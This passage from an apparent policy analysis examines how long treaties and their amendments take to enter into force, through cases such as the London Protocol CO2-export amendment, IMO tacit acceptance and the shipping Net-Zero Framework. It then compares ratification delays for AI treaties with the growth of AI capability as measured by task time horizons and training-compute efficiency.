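The study also shows that treaties become less likely to enter into force the longer they wait. By 2007, 2,030 of the treaties were in force, and fewer than 10 per cent of these had taken more than five years. Another 565 were not in force, and about 60 per cent of those had already waited longer than that. So of the roughly 540 treaties that took or had already waited more than five years, fewer than four in ten had entered into force by 2007. Some of the rest may have done so since.

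These results should be applied to amendments with caution. A bilateral treaty needs two ratifications, so neither government can leave ratification to others. Haftel and Thompson point out that leaders can take credit for signing a multilateral treaty and expect someone else to prevent its entry into force. Leaders can also delay ratification to bargain with states that have already ratified.

*Environmental ratification moves* (Mazzega, 2024) covers 4,467 ratifications of 51 multilateral environmental treaties up to October 2023. For the 49 treaties with a recorded time from adoption to entry into force, the median was 1,615 days (about 4.4 years) and the longest was 17.2 years. The median time for a single state to ratify was 1,869 days (about 5.1 years). By treaty, that median ranged from 328 days for the Paris Agreement to 4,812 days (about 13.2 years) for a 1997 convention on shared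 rivers and lakes.

Mazzega's 4.4 years is a reasonable starting point for a broad multilateral text, but it is probably too optimistic for many amendments. He excluded amendments, and his figure can't include treaties that never entered into force because they have no lag to measure. New treaties can also have low ratification thresholds, as the High Seas Treaty did. An amendment that needs ratification by three quarters of a large membership has to wait for many of the slower states.

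He did not test which causes matter most, and doubted that anyone could separate them reliably. *Wait 'til next year?* (Irish, 2013) tested explanations using ratifications of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and its implementing treaties. It concluded that earlier research had given too much weight to national leaders and too little to legislators and formal requirements. This agrees with Haftel and Thompson's main result and with the IMF case, where the president's support was not enough.

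### A checklist for an estimate

An estimate should begin with the states whose acceptance the amendment requires. The table shows five possible causes of delay and the pattern each tends to produce in the depositary's list.

| Cause | What to find out | Typical pattern of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | How many acceptances the amendment needs, on what date the parties are counted, and whether any state is indispensable | Deposits continue, but the shortfall barely shrinks or even grows as new parties join |
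| Domestic vetoes | Which legislatures must approve, by what majority, and whether the government controls them | Most states have deposited, but one or a few are missing although their governments support the text |
| Cost | Which states must change their laws, spend money or give up trade | States with no new duties deposit, while those with the most to lose stay out |
| Linkage | Whether a government has tied its consent to a separate demand | A whole group of allies is missing, and new deposits do not come until the dispute moves |
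| Indifference | Whether the states needed for the threshold gain anything from the amendment | Deposits arrive slowly from all regions and increase after reminders or near a deadline |

The IMF reform is the clearest example of a domestic veto. Only eight more members accepted it in the two years after January 2014, but one of them, the United States, held more than 16 per cent of the votes. The Adapted CFE Treaty fits the pattern of linkage, since no NATO member deposited a ratification, and the Doha Amendment fits the pattern of indifference.

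The Basel Ban seems to have been delayed by several causes. Acceptances arrived over two decades, with Austria's in 1999, Argentina's in 2011 and Algeria's in 2017, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Basel Convention on the Control of transboundary Movements*. This slow pace suggests indifference or limited administrative capacity in many countries. The absence of Canada, Japan and Australia points to cost as another cause. The growing number of parties also made the threshold for entry into force uncertain until 2011.

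Deposit records alone cannot establish a cause. Allies may deposit together because they share a demand, as in linkage, or because they agreed to coordinate their procedures, as the EU members did over Doha. Government statements and parliamentary records usually show which explanation is right, and are worth checking first for any state that can block the amendment alone.

The pace of past deposits also predicts future ones poorly, because the first states to accept are usually those with simple procedures or strong interest, and the rest tend to be slower. In the IMF case, the share of votes rose by 40 points between December 2011 and the later count in 2012. At that rate the amendment would have passed 85 per cent within a few more months, but it took more than three years. A forecast for the Doha Amendment based on its best year, 2015, would have put the last necessary acceptance in 2018,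 two years too early.

It is better to estimate a date for each indispensable state and take the latest, since the amendment cannot enter into force before then. If an amendment needs three particular states, and they will probably take one, two and five years to ratify, the estimate is five years plus the waiting period, however quickly the other parties ratify. Where no state is indispensable, the forecaster can rank the parties by likely speed and estimate a date for the one that would complete the threshold. With 100 parties and a three-quarters rule, that is the 75th fastest party, not the typical one.

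The estimate should also include a separate probability that the amendment will never enter into force. That probability may be small if the amendment needs only a small, fixed number of ratifications and places little burden on anyone. It should be much higher if a necessary state has made its consent conditional on a step that another government is unwilling to take, as NATO members did when they insisted that Russia withdraw from Moldova. An expected date is then of little use until the condition changes.

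## Acting before ratification or without it

States can avoid the long wait for ratifications by applying a text before it enters into force, or by agreeing in advance that certain changes will take effect without each party ratifying them separately. These procedures have saved years on changes that few governments opposed, but they have worked much less well on contested ones.

### Provisional application

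Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states "have in some other manner so agreed". States can therefore agree to provisional application years after the text is adopted. According to the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, they can do so through a separate treaty, a resolution of an international organisation or conference, or a declaration that the other states accept.

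Under the guide, a state that applies a text provisionally is bound to perform it in good faith and is responsible for breaches, unless the states concerned have agreed otherwise. The state can leave more easily than it could leave a treaty in force, normally by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Otherwise, provisional application continues until the text enters into force between the states concerned.

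A state that stops applying a treaty provisionally is still liable for what it did while the treaty applied. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, in 1994 and applied it provisionally, but never ratified it. In 2009 it gave notice that it would not become a party. In 2014 an arbitral tribunal ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos over measures it had taken before that notice.

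Russia argued that its government could not accept such arbitration without parliament's approval. The treaty required signatories to apply it provisionally only where this was consistent with their constitution, laws and regulations. A Dutch court annulled the award in 2016 because of this clause, and an appeal court restored it in 2020.

Many governments need limits on provisional application because their constitutions restrict what they can apply before parliament approves it. Under the guide, states may write such limits into their agreement. But a state that agrees to provisional application without them cannot later cite its own law to excuse non-compliance, unless its consent plainly violated a fundamental rule of that law on who may give it. Drafters therefore need to ask each government, before the agreement is final, what it can lawfully apply provisionally.

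Broad limits on provisional application can leave much of a text without effect. Governments applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. They had to follow a large part of it only where their existing laws allowed, so some conflicting laws survived for decades.

### Carbon dioxide exports under the London Protocol

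The 1996 London Protocol restricts dumping waste at sea. Its parties amended it in 2006 to allow the storage of carbon dioxide under the seabed, but Article 6 still prohibited exporting waste for dumping. A country without suitable rock formations therefore could not send its carbon dioxide to one that had them. On 30 October 2009, the parties adopted an amendment, proposed by Norway, that allows such exports if the two countries agree on who is responsible for permits.

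The amendment enters into force on the sixtieth day after two thirds of the parties have accepted it, but only for those that have accepted it, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*. The number of acceptances needed has risen as the number of parties has grown. The 2019 figures below come from IEAGHG's *Positive Result on the London Protocol's CCS Export Amendment*, and the 2025 figures come from Dixon (2025), *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*.

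| Date | Parties | Acceptances needed | Acceptances received | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | 37 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 2019 | 51 | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| November 2025 | 55 | 37 | 15 | 22 |

Zero Emissions Platform's *From barrier to enabler* gives the 2009 requirement as 24 acceptances, but two thirds of 37 is 24.7, so 25 were needed. In ten years the amendment had gained six acceptances but was further from its threshold.

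On 11 October 2019 the parties to the London Protocol adopted a resolution that lets any of them apply the amendment provisionally by depositing a declaration. UiT's *Provisional Application of an Amendment to the London Protocol*, a legal analysis, describes the amendment as crucial to joint projects for storing carbon dioxide under the seabed. A collective decision mattered because the export ban protects the sea for every party. Without one, two countries that set the ban aside between themselves could have faced the objection that they were breaching a duty to the other parties.

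Norway began applying the amendment provisionally in June 2020. By the end of May 2026, the Dutch treaty register listed 16 acceptances, the latest from Japan, and 13 states applying the amendment provisionally (Overheid.nl, *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol*). If the protocol had 55 parties, the amendment still needed 21 more acceptances to enter into force, but exports no longer depended on that. Dixon counted ten bilateral agreements by November 2025 and reported that provisional application had enabled Northern Lights, a Norwegian storage project that was already operating. In October 2026, Germany signed export agreements with Denmark and the Netherlands (Ranevska 2026, *Germany Signs CO2 Export Agreements With Denmark And The Netherlands*).

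Provisional application does not seem to have discouraged governments from ratifying the amendment, although it might be expected to remove their reason to do so. Ten states accepted the amendment in the six years or so after the resolution, compared with six in the previous ten years. All 13 states that apply it provisionally have also accepted it. Growing interest in carbon storage probably explains much of the increase, so the resolution may not have caused it.

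The amendment suits provisional application because it lifts a prohibition. A country that wants to export carbon dioxide benefits immediately and needs only one willing partner. The Doha targets, by contrast, imposed limits, and few if any parties chose to apply them provisionally. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol also adopted a restrictive amendment, which would prohibit marine geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the ocean) except for research. Dixon counted nine acceptances by November 2025. This amendment covers only ocean fertilisation, and the parties want to add newer techniques. They are debating whether they can amend an amendment that is not yet in force.

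### Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

Provisional application still requires each state to volunteer, while tacit acceptance treats a state's silence as consent. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted tacit acceptance after its main safety convention proved almost impossible to update.

The 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) set standards for matters such as ship construction, fire protection and lifeboats. Two thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it could enter into force. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none entered into force.

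In 1971 the organisation's assembly called for a faster way to amend its treaties. Other UN agencies, including those for civil aviation and health, could already change technical rules without each member ratifying them. Governments put tacit acceptance into the 1972 regulations on preventing collisions at sea, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships (MARPOL) and a new SOLAS convention in 1974. The new SOLAS also incorporated the stalled amendments, but states had to ratify it in the ordinary way, and it entered into force in 1980.

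The table shows how the deadlines run for technical annexes.

| Step | SOLAS 1974 | MARPOL |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation of the proposal | At least 6 months before the committee considers it | At least 6 months before the committee considers it |
| Adoption | Two thirds of parties present and voting | Two thirds of parties present and voting |
| Period for objections | 2 years, or a shorter period of at least 1 year | At least 10 months |
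| Objections that block the amendment | More than a third of parties, or parties with half of world merchant tonnage | At least a third of parties, or parties with half of world merchant tonnage |
| Entry into force | 6 months after the objection period | 6 months after the objection period |
| Shortest time from adoption | 18 months | 16 months |

Under the 1974 rule, an amendment binds every party that does not object, unless enough parties object to block it. Suppose a convention has 90 parties, of which 40 accept an amendment, five object and 45 do nothing. Under the 1960 rule the amendment fails, because it needs 60 acceptances and has only 40. Under the 1974 rule it enters into force for 85 parties, because blocking it would take 31 objections.

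States have since amended the 1974 convention 58 times. Many of these changes concern equipment and procedures that most governments are content to leave to specialists. Changes to the convention's articles and the first chapter of its annex still require explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties. The tonnage rule also gives extra weight to states with large ship registries, such as Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, so a group of them much smaller than a third of the parties could block a change.

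### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls substances that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties use an "adjustment" to tighten the timetable for a substance they already control, without ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the depositary notifies the parties, and no party can opt out.

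Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In September 2007 the parties used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons by ten years, to 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones, with small allowances for servicing old equipment. The adjustment took effect in May 2008.

The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer, to the substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol. It needed only 20 ratifications and entered into force in January 2019. The United States did not ratify it until October 2022.

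The parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, so the power to outvote a minority has mostly encouraged compromise. The protocol also has a fund that helps developing countries pay for the changes. The protocol's record is therefore good evidence that states will accept binding adjustments to a timetable when they already agree on the goal and share the cost. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a majority imposed an expensive measure on a large, unwilling state.

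### How common these procedures are

A survey of 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015 found that only 335, or 48.5 per cent, had provisions on amendment. Some had separate rules for different parts of the treaty, so the 335 agreements contained 491 procedures, which the survey grouped into four families.

| Family of procedure | Share of the 491 | Average number of amendments per treaty by 2015 |
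|---|---|---|
| Every party must consent before the amendment takes effect | About a third | 0.87 |
| Every party must agree to adoption, but each can then stay out | 20% | 0.62 |
| A majority can adopt, and each party can stay out | 39% | 2.75 |
| A majority can adopt, and the change binds everyone or forces objectors to leave | 6% | 1.40 |

Agreements without amendment provisions averaged 0.10 amendments. These differences do not prove that a procedure causes more amendments. Treaties with majority rules tend to have more members, and many of their procedures apply to annexes, which often contain lists and technical standards that need regular updates.

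The third family also includes both fast and slow procedures. It covers amendments that a majority adopts and three quarters of the parties must then ratify, as well as amendments that take effect unless states object. The Doha Amendment would fall into the same group as a routine change to a technical list.

The survey's detailed figures show that 69 of the 163 amendment procedures that apply only to annexes, or 42 per cent, are opt-out procedures, which bind every party that does not object. Only five of the other 328 procedures work this way. Governments have thus been fairly willing to treat silence as consent to changes in annexes, but hardly ever to changes in a treaty's main text.

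There was no clear trend towards faster amendment procedures over the decades. Treaties that included the United States or Russia were more likely to require every party's consent. A drafter who wants a rapid procedure for amending a treaty's core obligations will therefore find few precedents, especially among treaties that include major powers.

### Opt-outs from the 2024 health amendments

The International Health Regulations require states to detect and report outbreaks that could spread across borders. Under the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), amendments to the regulations bind every state that does not reject them within a set period. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's members vote, adopted amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. Among other changes, the amendments created an alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and required each state to name an authority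 to coordinate its work under the regulations.

WHO notified governments of the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations on 19 September 2024. Governments had ten months to reject them. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, 475 days after adoption. By contrast, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, requires 60 ratifications.

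The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline. The administration argued that they would give WHO too much influence over American health policy. The United States had joined the consensus a year earlier, under President Joe Biden, but reversed its position after the change of government. Italy also rejected the amendments. They still took effect for the states that had accepted them by staying silent.

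An amendment that speeds up a procedure can leave the parties with different deadlines if they are free to reject it. The ten-month and twelve-month periods came from a 2022 amendment, which shortened them from 18 and 24 months. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected that change, so the older periods still applied to them, and the 2024 amendments could not bind them until September 2026.

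The split is tolerable for health rules because a country that reports outbreaks quickly still helps others, even if a few governments have opted out. But a state that rejects a new duty may be the one whose cooperation matters most in the next outbreak. The procedure allows the amendments to go ahead without that state, but it cannot secure the state's cooperation.

### The shipping Net-Zero Framework

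The IMO's Net-Zero Framework is a harder test of tacit acceptance because it would put a price on emissions. It would limit the greenhouse gas intensity of fuel used by ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce more than 85 per cent of shipping emissions. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund. The rules would form part of MARPOL Annex VI, which covers air pollution from ships.

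In April 2025 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. The vote only cleared the text for circulation. Adoption in October would have started the objection period, and the rules could have taken effect in 2027 without any country ratifying them.

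Before the October meeting, the United States threatened to respond with tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year*. Ammonia Energy Association's *IMO* describes a push to replace tacit with explicit acceptance if the framework passed. MARPOL allows the committee to make that choice when it adopts an amendment. Under explicit acceptance, the framework would have needed approval from two thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of world tonnage. This would have brought back much of the difficulty that defeated the amendments to the 1960 SOLAS.

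Singapore moved to delay adoption, and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote. The motion passed by 57 to 49, according to Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell. Opponents had an advantage because postponement needed only a simple majority, while adoption needed two thirds. The IMO (2025) announced that the session would resume after a year, during which members would work towards consensus. The adjournment also delayed an unrelated plan for an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, as DNV noted in *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025).

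Support recovered slightly in spring 2026. Schandert (2026), in *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*, counted 55 states speaking for the framework and 51 for reopening or weakening it. Supporters would have needed 71 votes if all 106 states had been entitled to vote on adoption and had voted as they spoke. The committee set up a working group and let states propose further changes to the approved draft, according to the IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026). It planned to resume the adoption session on 4 December.

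The working group finished on 27 November without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) cites a University College London summary which found that most states that spoke still backed the original design. But Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations had begun to argue that mandatory payments fell outside Annex VI. On 30 November the IMO extended the committee's regular meeting into the day reserved for adoption, which ruled out a vote.

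At the end of that meeting, the committee approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The new text replaces the two levels of emissions targets with a single curve that splits later, but does not specify the date of the split or the targets. It would also let companies invest in projects to cut shipping emissions, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Shortly before the meeting closed, Schuler wrote in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) that the original framework was technically still available but increasingly unlikely to pass unchanged.

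Talks resume in April 2027. Substantive changes must circulate for six months before adoption, as IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez explained in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). The rules would enter into force 16 months after adoption, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). If governments settled a text at the end of April, they could adopt it around the end of October 2027 at the earliest, and it would enter into force around the end of February 2029. Carbon Brief also gives 2029 as the earliest date for the measures, and ships would have to comply by 2030. This timeline assumes a text can win the necessary votes, and Tonga has already warned that it only postpones the main disputes.

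### Whether fast procedures avoid political conflict

Tacit acceptance removes delay caused by indifference. If the Doha Amendment had bound every party that did not object, the many governments that had nothing against it would not have needed to act, and it would probably have entered into force years earlier. The procedure also helps states with few treaty lawyers, since they need to act only when they disagree.

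Tacit acceptance gives states a reason to fight an amendment earlier, though they can still disagree over cost or demand concessions on another subject. When an amendment needs ratification, a government can vote for it, take credit for the agreement and decide later whether to be bound. Under tacit acceptance, adoption starts the period after which the rules will bind the government, so a government that dislikes them has to stop the vote or take the more visible step of objecting.

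The shipping dispute fits this account. The framework had a large majority in April 2025, when approval bound nobody, and lost it in October, when adoption would have started the deadline. American pressure also increased between the two votes, so the procedure was not the only cause. But the attempt to switch to explicit acceptance suggests that some governments cared strongly about how the rules would take effect, as well as their content.

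Even adoption might not have been final. The Maritime Executive reported that supporters feared a narrow result would lack enough authority, since states could still overturn it afterwards. The 57 states that voted for delay would have been more than enough to block the amendment if most were parties to Annex VI and later objected. Some of them probably wanted more time and might have accepted the result, so the vote does not show that a blocking group existed.

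The health amendments were easier to adopt, partly because governments could reject them afterwards without blocking them for other states. An opt-out works less well for a price on shipping emissions, since owners could re-register their ships in a state that had rejected it. If a rule needs nearly every state to take part, an easy opt-out may only delay the conflict from adoption to the objection period.

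Early conflict still has an advantage, because by December 2026 governments knew that the framework lacked enough support and could start to change it. Supporters of the Adapted CFE Treaty had a signed text for years before it became clear that the treaty would never take effect. But shipping companies have benefited little from this clarity so far, because they still do not know which rules to plan for.

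### The objection about consent

Critics argue that tacit acceptance and binding votes weaken the principle that a state chooses its own obligations. A government may become bound because an understaffed ministry missed the deadline to object, and a parliament may never debate a rule that affects its citizens. The US executive branch joined the consensus on the health amendments in 2024 and rejected them in 2025 without a vote in Congress on either decision.

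Defenders reply that states consented to the procedure when they ratified the original treaty. Most fast procedures also let a state reject a particular change, and a state can usually withdraw from the treaty as a last resort. Of the 491 procedures in the survey, only 16 could bind a party that stayed in the treaty without agreeing to the change. These generally concerned limited matters or minor changes.

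Prior consent covers a change only if the state could reasonably have expected the procedure to produce it. The argument from prior consent is therefore convincing for a new lifeboat standard or an earlier date for phasing out a substance, which a legislature could foresee when it approved the original treaty. It is less convincing for a new system of payments, so the dispute over the scope of Annex VI matters even if some delegations are using it to delay the framework.

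Governments can partly address the problem at home by notifying parliament when an amendment is first circulated, giving a committee time to examine it before the adoption vote, and filing a temporary rejection if the examination runs late. Small states may need the treaty's secretariat to warn them directly before the deadline. These safeguards take staff and attention, but less than ratifying every technical change in full.

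Requiring ratification also holds back states that want to act. Under the 1960 convention, governments that had not considered an amendment counted in practice as opponents, and their inaction kept safety rules from taking effect for states that had approved them. A fair procedure has to protect a government's right to refuse without giving inaction the same weight as an objection.

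## How ratification delay compares with the pace of AI progress

The first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. On 23 October 2026, 778 days later, it had one of the five ratifications it needs. Over roughly the same period, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every few months. A text that waits this long can take effect in conditions its negotiators did not plan for, although this affects some kinds of text much more than others.

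### The AI convention's ratification record

The convention comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union and lets non-members join its treaties. Each party must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also address the risks from other private companies, but have more freedom in how they do so. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

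The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. They were 15 Council of Europe members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention, at a ministerial meeting in Moldova on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council members. Because the EU is not a member, the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

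This is a low threshold, and no single state can block it. Any three of the 15 Council members that have signed, plus one other signatory, would be enough. The entry-into-force rule therefore explains little of the delay.

Portfolio, drawing on an essay by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests two other reasons. First, signing is easier than taking a treaty through ministries and parliament, and it lets a government claim credit immediately for supporting the convention. Second, entry into force would set up a conference of the parties to interpret the text and monitor how states apply it. Governments that treat AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security may not want that scrutiny, especially if their competitors avoid it. The dates in the register are consistent with this account, since Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania all signed in 2026 but no state had ratified.

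Some web pages misreport the convention's status. In August 2025, Werner (2024) added an update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* claiming that the convention had passed its threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The update named the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, but the register shows only signatures for the United Kingdom and Norway and does not list France. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also found in December 2025 that no state had ratified. The Council of Europe is the depositary, so its own list is the one to check for the current status.

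The wait for ratifications followed more than five years of preparation and negotiation. The Council's Committee of Ministers called for a study of a possible legal framework in May 2019, and an expert committee delivered it in December 2020. A second committee published a first draft in June 2022. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), European Commission officials then deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate that November. Serious negotiation took about a year, from spring 2023 to the final draft in March 2024, and was much shorter than the preparation before it or the wait after it.

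### The agreement signed in Shanghai

A second AI treaty has moved faster. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The first signatories included Brazil, Russia and Serbia, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries. By 12 August, China counted 38 founding members, none from the EU or the G7, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a commentary by Anna Sytnik, a member of the BRICS–Russia expert council.

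China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, 113 days after the signing. The text of its decision appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The Russian government followed later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the depositary, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

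Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, which would mean it is already in force. But the article gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so it may have confused the two. Sytnik noted in September that many founders had not finished ratifying, and in mid-November a Chinese state newspaper still described the organisation as in preparation.

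The comparison with the European convention gives little indication of how quickly states would ratify limits on AI. Sytnik describes an organisation restricted to civilian uses of AI, with one vote per member and no compulsory arbitration. Its planned work includes training, joint projects and coordinating technical standards. Joining offers practical benefits and requires little change to national law. China also proposed the organisation and will host it, so it had more reason than any other state to ratify quickly.

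### What AI systems gained in the meantime

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by the American company Anthropic in February 2025, and 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August. By spring 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least a sixteenfold increase in a little over a year. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent but hardly changes the trend.

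Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period. METR's January 2026 figures imply 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months, using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires an 80 per cent success rate.

Doubling times of 122 days (four months) and 207 days (nearly seven months) cover much of this range. The first is close to the institute's estimate. The second is slightly slower than METR's long-run trend, so it allows for some slowdown.

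### Growth during a delay

If a quantity doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a delay of L days. The exponent is the number of doublings in the delay. For example, a quantity that doubles every 122 days doubles twice in 244 days, so it grows fourfold.

| Delay | Days | Growth if the doubling time is 122 days | Growth if it is 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical short waiting period | 90 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
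| Signing of the Shanghai agreement to China's approval | 113 | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| One year | 365 | 8 times | 3.4 times |
| 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations | 475 | 15 times | 4.9 times |
| Two years | 730 | 63 times | 11.5 times |
| AI convention, to 23 October 2026 | 778 | 83 times | 13.5 times |
| High Seas Treaty | 943 | 212 times | 23.5 times |

Suppose negotiators adopt a text that requires extra testing for any system that can complete a four-hour task, because only a few systems can do so at the time. If the text takes a year to enter into force, the leading systems will by then handle tasks of about 32 hours at the faster rate, or nearly 14 hours at the slower one. The four-hour threshold may cover a large share of the systems on the market, including many that nobody meant to regulate.

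The results are very sensitive to the doubling time. With METR's figure of 89 days, growth over two years is almost 300-fold instead of 63-fold. A drafter can therefore rely on the table for the general size of the problem, but not for any particular figure.

The formula stops giving useful answers for the longest lags. Over the Doha Amendment's 2,945 days, the task length would grow from one hour to about nine years of full-time work at the slower rate (about 19,000 times) and to almost 9,000 years at the faster one (18 million times). Nobody could assemble a set of such tasks or time people doing them, and there is no reason to expect a trend to continue through 24 doublings. The calculation supports only the conclusion that a capability threshold chosen at adoption would be useless by the time such an amendment took effect.

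### How much delay a rule can tolerate

The formula is more useful in reverse. A drafter can decide how much growth could occur before a rule stops doing its job, then multiply D by the number of doublings in that growth to get the longest tolerable delay. A rule that still works after fourfold growth, or two doublings, can be delayed 244 days at the faster rate and 414 at the slower one, or about eight and fourteen months. For tenfold growth, the limits are about 405 and 688 days.

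Few existing procedures take eight months or less. The 2007 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol took effect about eight months after it was adopted. Tacit acceptance under MARPOL takes at least 16 months, longer than either limit for fourfold growth. Even the Kyoto Protocol's 90-day wait after the last ratification would take up more than a third of the eight months.

The count should also start when negotiators settle the figure in the rule, which may be well before they adopt the text. The AI convention's drafters had finished by March 2024, almost six months before the first signature. If negotiators take a capability level from tests that are already six months old, a rule with a 244-day allowance has only about two months left for adoption, ratification and any waiting period.

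### A fixed limit on training compute

Some proposed rules limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, rather than measuring capability. Compute is easier to define, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But a fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time because developers find ways to get the same performance from less compute.

If this efficiency improves threefold a year, a training run at the limit would achieve as much after one year as a run three times larger would have achieved at adoption. After two years, the multiple would be nine. In a faster case, with sixfold improvement a year, the multiples would be six and 36. If the limit was 10^26 operations, then after two years a developer who stayed within it could train a model that would have required 9 × 10^26 operations at adoption, or 3.6 × 10^27 in the faster case.

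| Delay | Effective loosening at threefold a year | Effective loosening at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| One year | 3 times | 6 times |
| Two years | 9 times | 36 times |
| Time until the limit is four times looser | About 15 months | About 9 months |

To keep the limit equally strict, the parties would have to cut it to a third or a sixth of its previous level every year. If each cut needed a ratified amendment, the limit in force would always be out of date.

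Delay also lets developers legally train models above the planned limit until the treaty enters into force, and some may hurry to do so. The treaty would not normally apply to that earlier training, and cutting the limit later would not change this. The parties could regulate how companies use those models, but only if the treaty's text provided for it.

### Limits of these estimates

Time horizons become unreliable at the high end, where they would matter most to a treaty. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is best read as a minimum. A doubled time horizon also does not mean doubled danger, because the tasks come largely from software work and a system that succeeds half the time may be of little use to an employer or a criminal who needs it to succeed nearly every time.

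Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. It reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A steady yearly gain has no constant doubling time, so the formula does not apply to this index. The index and the time horizon both indicate rapid progress, but only growth in the time horizon can be described in terms such as "eight times in a year".

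It is also unclear whether recent rates of progress will last. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that, if the trend holds, AI systems could by some point in 2027 complete tasks that take a person weeks. Anthropic sells these systems, so it has an interest in the claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its median expert expected much slower progress, with AI outperforming top professionals in almost all non-physical occupations around 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

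These forecasts predict different achievements, so they do not directly contradict each other. But a drafter cannot know whether an amendment adopted in 2027 will take effect after two doublings or six. This uncertainty is a reason to avoid fixed figures in provisions that are slow to change.

### Whether delay makes a text obsolete

The calculations apply to rules that depend on a number, a list or a description of current technology. The AI convention has very few such rules. Stoyanova explains that the expert committee's 2020 study suggested a framework convention as one option because detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to be bound by general ones, and rigid rules might hold back innovation. The final text defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

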